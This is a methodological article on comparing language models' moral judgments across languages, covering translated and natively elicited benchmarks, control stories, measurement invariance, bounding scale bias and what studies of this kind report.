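A translated benchmark usually keeps the moral judgments of the people who first labelled it. If a model does worse on the Hindi translation of an American benchmark, it may be giving answers that Hindi speakers would accept. *One Model, Many Morals* addressed this by supplementing three translated benchmarks with judgments that speakers of each language gave on scenarios in that language. It tested 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

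The main measure is weighted F1, which combines how many correct answers of each type a model finds with how many of its answers of that type are correct. A score of 1 is perfect. These are the scores against the judgments collected in each language:

| Language | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

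This rules out faulty translation of the scenarios and the use of American labels for everyone as explanations for the English advantage. But each language now has its own scenarios and judges, so the Hindi scenarios may be harder, or their judges may have disagreed more. With 194 scenarios per language, a difference of a few hundredths, such as the one between Spanish and Chinese, could also be due to chance, but the gap between English and Hindi is far too large for that.

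The Hindi score is so low that it may have little to do with moral values. If a task has two options that are right equally often, random guessing gives an F1 of about 0.5, and always choosing the same option gives about 0.33. A model that understood the scenarios but held somewhat different values would normally score higher than that. The small models in particular may have misread the Hindi text, favoured one option or failed to give usable answers.

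The Chinese benchmark supports the English advantage less than the paper suggests. The models did best on it in Russian, with an F1 of 0.51, and English, Chinese and Spanish followed closely. The researchers turned the benchmark's multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no judgments. If "yes" was right about half the time, even the best score was hardly better than guessing, so the order of the languages means little.

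The study also tested whether the MFQ-2 profiles of the people who judged the native scenarios predicted the models' choices in each language. It used five foundations, with equality and proportionality merged into fairness. Four of the 30 tests were significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. Fairness was a significant predictor in English and Spanish, but in opposite directions, and authority and purity were significant in Russian. Care was not significant in any of the six languages.

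This analysis looks at one language at a time, so it doesn't require the MFQ-2 to be comparable between countries. The failed purity test across nations therefore doesn't undermine the Russian purity result. That result is still one among many tests, and it would need replication before anyone relied on it.

These open models clearly agree with local speakers more in some languages than in others, and bad translation of the scenarios isn't the main reason. The evidence doesn't show that the models apply English speakers' values in other languages, because a model with poor Hindi could get the same scores whatever its values.

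### Control stories

Even a real difference between languages may be unrelated to the moral question the researcher is studying. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, used control stories to check for this. He hypothesized that models absorb from each language its speakers' experience of government. For instance, where officials are corrupt, people may find it more acceptable to pay a bribe for a permit, and models prompted in their language might also rate it as more acceptable.

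One study tested six models in nine languages, from Danish, spoken in a country with very little corruption, to Bengali, spoken where corruption is much more common. The models rated stories about institutional matters, such as bribery, tax evasion and whistleblowing, and control stories about private matters, such as deceiving a friend or dividing something fairly. If a translation of the answer scale makes every act look more acceptable in Bengali, the ratings of both kinds of story should rise. A larger difference between languages on the institutional stories would point to something specific to institutions.

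The first study did not support its hypothesis. On a scale from 1 to 5, a story's average rating typically had a standard deviation across languages of 0.188 for institutional stories and 0.200 for the controls. Language accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the variance in the 48,128 ratings. The standard deviation of GPT-4o-mini's care scores across Aksoy's eight languages is larger, at about 0.4. The difference is partly because Powdthavee averaged over six models, whose shifts can cancel out.

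Powdthavee suspected that explicit mentions of bribery or corruption trigger the same trained response in every language, so for the second study he added versions of the stories that left the institutional failure unstated. His main planned test, which compared these ambiguous versions with the explicit ones, narrowly missed significance (p = .086). However, responses varied more across languages for the ambiguous versions than for the controls (p = .007), which was not true of the explicit versions.

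Differences in the translations may have contributed to that result. The ambiguous stories had one translation per language, while the explicit and control stories had two, one direct and one culturally adapted. Averaging two versions with unrelated quirks of wording reduces the effect of those quirks by about 29 percent, which could make the explicit and control stories look more stable across languages than the ambiguous ones. But the adapted versions might also have added variation, as they seem to have done in the first study, so the net effect is unclear.

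Powdthavee also tested whether ratings differed more between languages whose institutions differed more. He measured institutional distance with published indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom. For the ambiguous stories, the correlation was 0.158 and not significant. It rose to 0.517 (p = .033) when he left out Chinese, but he chose to do so after seeing the results and treats the finding as a hypothesis for future studies. The Hindi ratings also fit the theory poorly. They were consistently the most permissive on institutional stories, although other languages in the sample had worse corruption scores.

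The study contains no human ratings of the stories, so even a strong correlation with the indices would show only that the models' answers vary with institutions. People's answers might not vary in the same way.

The control stories were more informative about DeepSeek, the only Chinese model in the study. In Chinese, it rated the institutional acts in the first study as less acceptable than four Western models did (an average of 2.36 against 2.84). A general tendency to give low ratings in Chinese can't explain this, because DeepSeek rated the acts in the control stories as more acceptable than the Western models did (2.12 against 1.79). In English, the gap on the institutional stories was about half as large.

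In the second study, DeepSeek was again stricter on institutional stories in Chinese, and it didn't differ significantly from the Western models on the controls. Powdthavee attributes this to political content moderation, though he can't confirm this from his data. But the difference depends on both the subject and the language, and it appeared in both studies, so it is stronger evidence of a content-specific difference than a gap in average scores between two languages would be.

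## Designing and reporting a comparison

Researchers can learn from ratings with unmeasured bias by using control stories like Powdthavee's. They can also do so with several other designs, by answering a narrower question than which population a model resembles. Each design removes some sources of bias but still depends on an assumption.

### Designs that need less equivalence

The simplest design compares a model with one group of people who answered the same version of the instrument in the same language. *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (Li et al., 2025) used this design with posts from the Reddit forum on bad behaviour, and found five models more lenient than the forum's users. This design doesn't need scores that are comparable between populations, but it still assumes that the questions have the same bias in the model as in people, and it can't show which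 population the model is nearest to. The people and the model also have to read the same text, because translating the posts changed the models' verdicts in that study.

A second design compares contrasts between scenarios within one language. Suppose people answering in Spanish give lying to a stranger an average acceptability of 2.2 and lying to a friend 1.4, while a model gives 3.0 and 2.2. The model looks more permissive about both lies, but that could be a habit of giving high ratings. The contrast between the lies is 0.8 in both cases. Let h₁ and h₂ be the people's unbiased ratings of the two scenarios, m₁ and m₂ the model's, and b and c constant shifts in the people's and the model's answers. Then

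[(m₁ + c) − (m₂ + c)] − [(h₁ + b) − (h₂ + b)] = (m₁ − m₂) − (h₁ − h₂)

Both shifts cancel, even if they differ from each other, so the researcher can say that the model distinguishes between friends and strangers about as much as people do.

As with the comparison of pushing and switching in the trolley dilemmas, the shifts cancel only if they affect both scenarios equally, which is less likely when ratings are near either end of the scale. The model and the people must also use the same range of the scale. If the model compresses its answers to three quarters of the human range, a true contrast of 0.8 becomes 0.6. The safest choice is a pair of scenarios that differ in only one detail and get ratings near the middle of the scale.

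Researchers can also compare single items without calculating a trait score. Suppose that 30 percent of people rate a loyalty item 5, 50 percent rate it 4 and 20 percent rate it 3, while the model answers 5 in every run. Researchers can then report that the model gave the same answer as 30 percent of people, which is more informative than the difference of 0.9 between the averages. The comparison is still valid only if the question and the answer labels mean the same thing in the survey and in the prompt. Researchers who compare many items this way should report all of them, since some will match by chance.

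### Natively elicited judgments and UniMoral

The fourth design uses natively elicited judgments, which speakers of each language give on material in that language. It assumes that the material makes sense to those speakers and that the respondents are typical of them.

UniMoral, a dataset in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, shows how hard this is to achieve. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, built it in five steps:

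1. They took 16 dilemmas from three established tests of moral reasoning. In one, a man considers stealing a drug that might save his dying wife. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote similar dilemmas in English, varying the main influence on the decision, such as emotion, law or culture.
2. The model also wrote two possible actions for each dilemma.
3. Kumar and Jurgens added 200 dilemmas from Reddit, which they chose to cover a wide range of topics and had a model rephrase.
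4. SeamlessM4T-v2, a translation model, translated everything into the other five languages, and people checked the results.
5. Speakers of each language, recruited through the online platform Prolific, chose an action for each dilemma. They also filled in the MFQ-2 and a questionnaire on cultural values. Three people judged each dilemma.

The judgments are therefore native to each language, but the dilemmas are translated. *One Model, Many Morals*, which tested 13 models on UniMoral, wrongly describes both as native. The error matters because bad translation could explain part of the gap between the models' scores of 0.75 in English and 0.32 in Hindi. Harder subjects can't explain the gap, because the dilemmas are the same in both languages.

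The checks could miss translation errors, as one of the published examples shows. Kevin, a police officer, has orders to arrest his cousin on weak evidence. In English, his second option is to hold off and investigate further, which risks more victims but leaves open the possibility that his cousin is innocent. The Chinese version, as Kumar and Jurgens print it, gives the risks but leaves out the action and the reason for taking it. It also uses the word for a cousin on the father's side in the story, but the word for other cousins in the first option. It is still reasonable to compare Chinese participants with a model prompted in Chinese, because both see the same faulty text, but not to compare Chinese participants' choices on this dilemma with those of English speakers, who read a different version.

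Translation faults probably aren't the main reason for the Hindi score, though, because garbled text would usually move scores towards chance, and the models scored well below chance.

Using only three judges per dilemma also limits how well any model can do. Suppose 60 percent of a language's speakers prefer the first action. The majority of three randomly chosen speakers will prefer it with probability

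0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.65

On dilemmas like this, a model that always picked the more popular action would match only 65 percent of the labels. With 25 judges per dilemma, it would match about 85 percent. If speakers of one language disagree more than speakers of another, models will score lower in the first language even if they represent both populations' views equally well. Majority labels can also hide minority views, as *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) acknowledges about its own data. Comparing the model's answers with the share of people who chose each action avoids hiding those views, but it needs more than three judges per dilemma.

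The number of people is also small. In the part of the dataset that *One Model, Many Morals* used, each participant judged seven dilemmas, so the 582 judgments in each language came from about 83 people. Kumar and Jurgens timed each survey's start to suit regions where its language is common, but they note that the data reflect people who choose to work on Prolific.

A fully native dataset would start by asking people in each country which dilemmas they face. Chinese and Western students listed different immoral acts, which suggests that these dilemmas would differ too. *MET* introduces a newer multilingual benchmark, MCLASH, partly because direct translation fails to adapt culture-specific items. But if each language has its own dilemmas, they may be why a model's scores differ between languages.

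### How to bound a bias

Some questions require a scale score, and the researcher may be unable to remove its bias. In that case, the researcher can still work out how large the bias would have to be to change the conclusion.

Suppose a model's average on a six-item scale is 0.40 points above the human average. Let d(p) be the amount by which bias raises the model's answer to item p relative to people's. With n items,

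true difference = observed difference − Σ d(p) / n

If at most k items are biased, and none by more than s points, the bias in the composite score can't exceed

k × s / n

If a model's mean score on a six-item scale is 0.40 higher than the human mean, and two items are each off by up to 0.5, those items can shift the difference by at most 2 × 0.5 / 6 = 0.17. The true difference then lies between 0.23 and 0.57, so the model's score really is higher. With three items each off by up to 0.8, the limit is 3 × 0.8 / 6 = 0.40. The true difference then lies between 0 and 0.80, and the whole observed difference may be an artefact.

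The calculation also works in reverse, by asking what it would take to explain away a difference of 0.40.

| Biased items | Shift needed in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.4 |

These are worst cases, in which every shift is in the same direction. Three shifts of 0.8 in random directions would typically produce a bias of about 0.23. But a response style often shifts items in the same direction, and a shift of only 0.4 in all six items is enough to produce the whole difference.

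Human data can suggest how many items with unequal intercepts to allow for. In the alignment results for the MFQ-2, the average nation had unequal intercepts on 0.3 of the six care items, 1.5 of the six loyalty items and 2.4 of the six purity items. Atari and colleagues have made their data public, so a researcher can also estimate how much the intercepts differed. An experiment that randomly assigns bilingual people to two language versions gives another estimate of the difference for each item.

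Those figures describe differences between groups of people, and a model may differ from people by more. The researcher can give the model a second competent translation, reworded instructions and a reversed answer scale, and record how much its answer to each item changes. For comparison, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found an average shift of 0.26 points between Lithuanian and English. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reports an order effect of about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, so a shift that large is plausible if the researcher hasn't balanced the order of the options.

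None of these sources directly measures the bias between the model and people, so the bound is only as reliable as the judgment used to set it. The bound is also meaningful only if the items measure the trait in the model, because otherwise there is no true difference to bound.

### One study from claim to report

In a hypothetical study, a team gives the Spanish MFQ-2 to 600 adults in Peru, 600 in Mexico, and a language model. The team first wants to report which country's moral values the model shares, but that would require scores on all six foundations to be comparable across both countries and the model. It therefore settles on a narrower claim, that the model gives higher loyalty ratings than people in Peru. As a secondary aim, it will examine which country the model is closer to if the human scores turn out to be comparable.

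Sühr and colleagues recommend tests that a wrong claim would probably fail. So the team making the comparison writes down in advance that it will drop the claim if the difference disappears under some reasonable wording of the prompt, or if a plausible bias could explain the difference.

People and the model both get the official Spanish items. The team translates the instructions and answer labels itself, and records who translated them, what the translators disagreed about and how they resolved their disagreements. It also commissions a second translation of the items as a check on the model. Li and colleagues published a good example of a translation record with their translated stories.

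The average loyalty score is 3.30 in Peru and 3.45 in Mexico. In the invariance tests, the loadings are equal, but the CFI falls by about .06 at the scalar step. Two items have higher intercepts in Mexico, by 0.5 and 0.4. Together they raise Mexico's six-item average by (0.5 + 0.4) / 6 = 0.15, which is the whole gap between the countries.

The team then gives the model all the items in one conversation, in the same order as the survey. It uses ten wordings of the instructions, each with the answer options in both orders, and runs each of the 20 versions ten times. The model answers every item. Its average loyalty score is 3.70, and across the versions the score ranges from 3.48 to 3.93, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

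The model scores above both countries, and it appears nearer to Mexico (0.25 points away) than to Peru (0.40) only because the two biased items make Mexico's average higher than Peru's. The team therefore drops the question of which country is nearer.

For the comparison with Peru, the team treats the 20 prompt versions as the sample, not the 200 runs, because runs of the same prompt share any quirk in its wording. The model's standard error is 0.12 / √20 = 0.027. Individual scores in Peru have a standard deviation of 0.76, so the human standard error is 0.76 / √600 = 0.031. Combining the two standard errors gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.08 for the difference between the model and Peru.

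The second translation moves one of the model's answers by 0.3 points and the others by less than 0.1. The largest shift between the two countries was 0.5, and only two items were affected. The team therefore allows for two items with a bias of up to 0.5, which adds 0.17 to the margin. The difference from Peru lies between 0.40 − 0.08 − 0.17 = 0.15 and 0.40 + 0.08 + 0.17 = 0.65. The team can write:

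> On the six loyalty items of the Spanish MFQ-2, the model's ratings averaged 0.40 points higher than those of 600 adults in Peru. This difference would still be positive if two of the items were each biased by up to 0.5 points. However, we have not shown that the items measure concern for loyalty in the model.

It should not write:

> The model shares the moral values of Mexicans more than those of Peruvians.

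The second sentence treats a difference produced by two biased items as a difference between nations. It also presents ratings on one scale as moral values in general, and assumes that the questionnaire measures the same thing in the model as in people.

Some published studies already limit their claims in this way. *Geometry of Values* (2026) used Google Translate to translate English dilemmas into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese. It states that its results test whether a model's behaviour carries over to another language, not whether the dilemmas have the same moral meaning across cultures.

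### What a report should disclose

Psychology papers rarely give readers enough information to judge a comparison. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues (2025), in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, reviewed 426 articles with open data and found 929 comparisons of scale scores in 96 of them. The original researchers had tested invariance for only 4 percent of the comparisons, and Maassen and colleagues couldn't reproduce any of the reported tests. When they ran 174 tests themselves, scalar invariance held in 26 percent and invariance failed completely in 58 percent. Readers of a paper that reports no test have little reason to assume that the scale would have passed one.

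The list below combines advice from two sources. Methodologists who work on invariance ask researchers to plan their decisions in advance and report them in enough detail for others to repeat the test. Sühr and colleagues ask anyone who attributes a human trait to an AI system to state a measurement hypothesis that the data could refute.

| What to disclose | Signs that a step was skipped |
|---|---|
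| The exact claim, and what result would count against it | The results are about ratings, but the abstract is about values |
| Who the human respondents were, when they answered and in which language | The baseline is just a country's name, or one language stands for several countries |
| Who or what translated each text, how people checked it and what they changed | The only evidence is a similarity score or the word "validated" |
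| The groups in the invariance test, the fit at each level, the criteria, any freed items, and the data and code | The paper cites a test on other populations, or reports only that the items correlate |
| What counted as a respondent when testing the instrument in the model, or that nobody tested it | Hundreds of runs of one prompt appear as the sample size |
| The model version, date, settings, full prompts, refusals and variation between prompts | There is one prompt and no count of refusals |
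| The largest plausible bias, where that figure comes from and whether the conclusion survives it | The paper names a nearest country on the basis of a few hundredths of a point |
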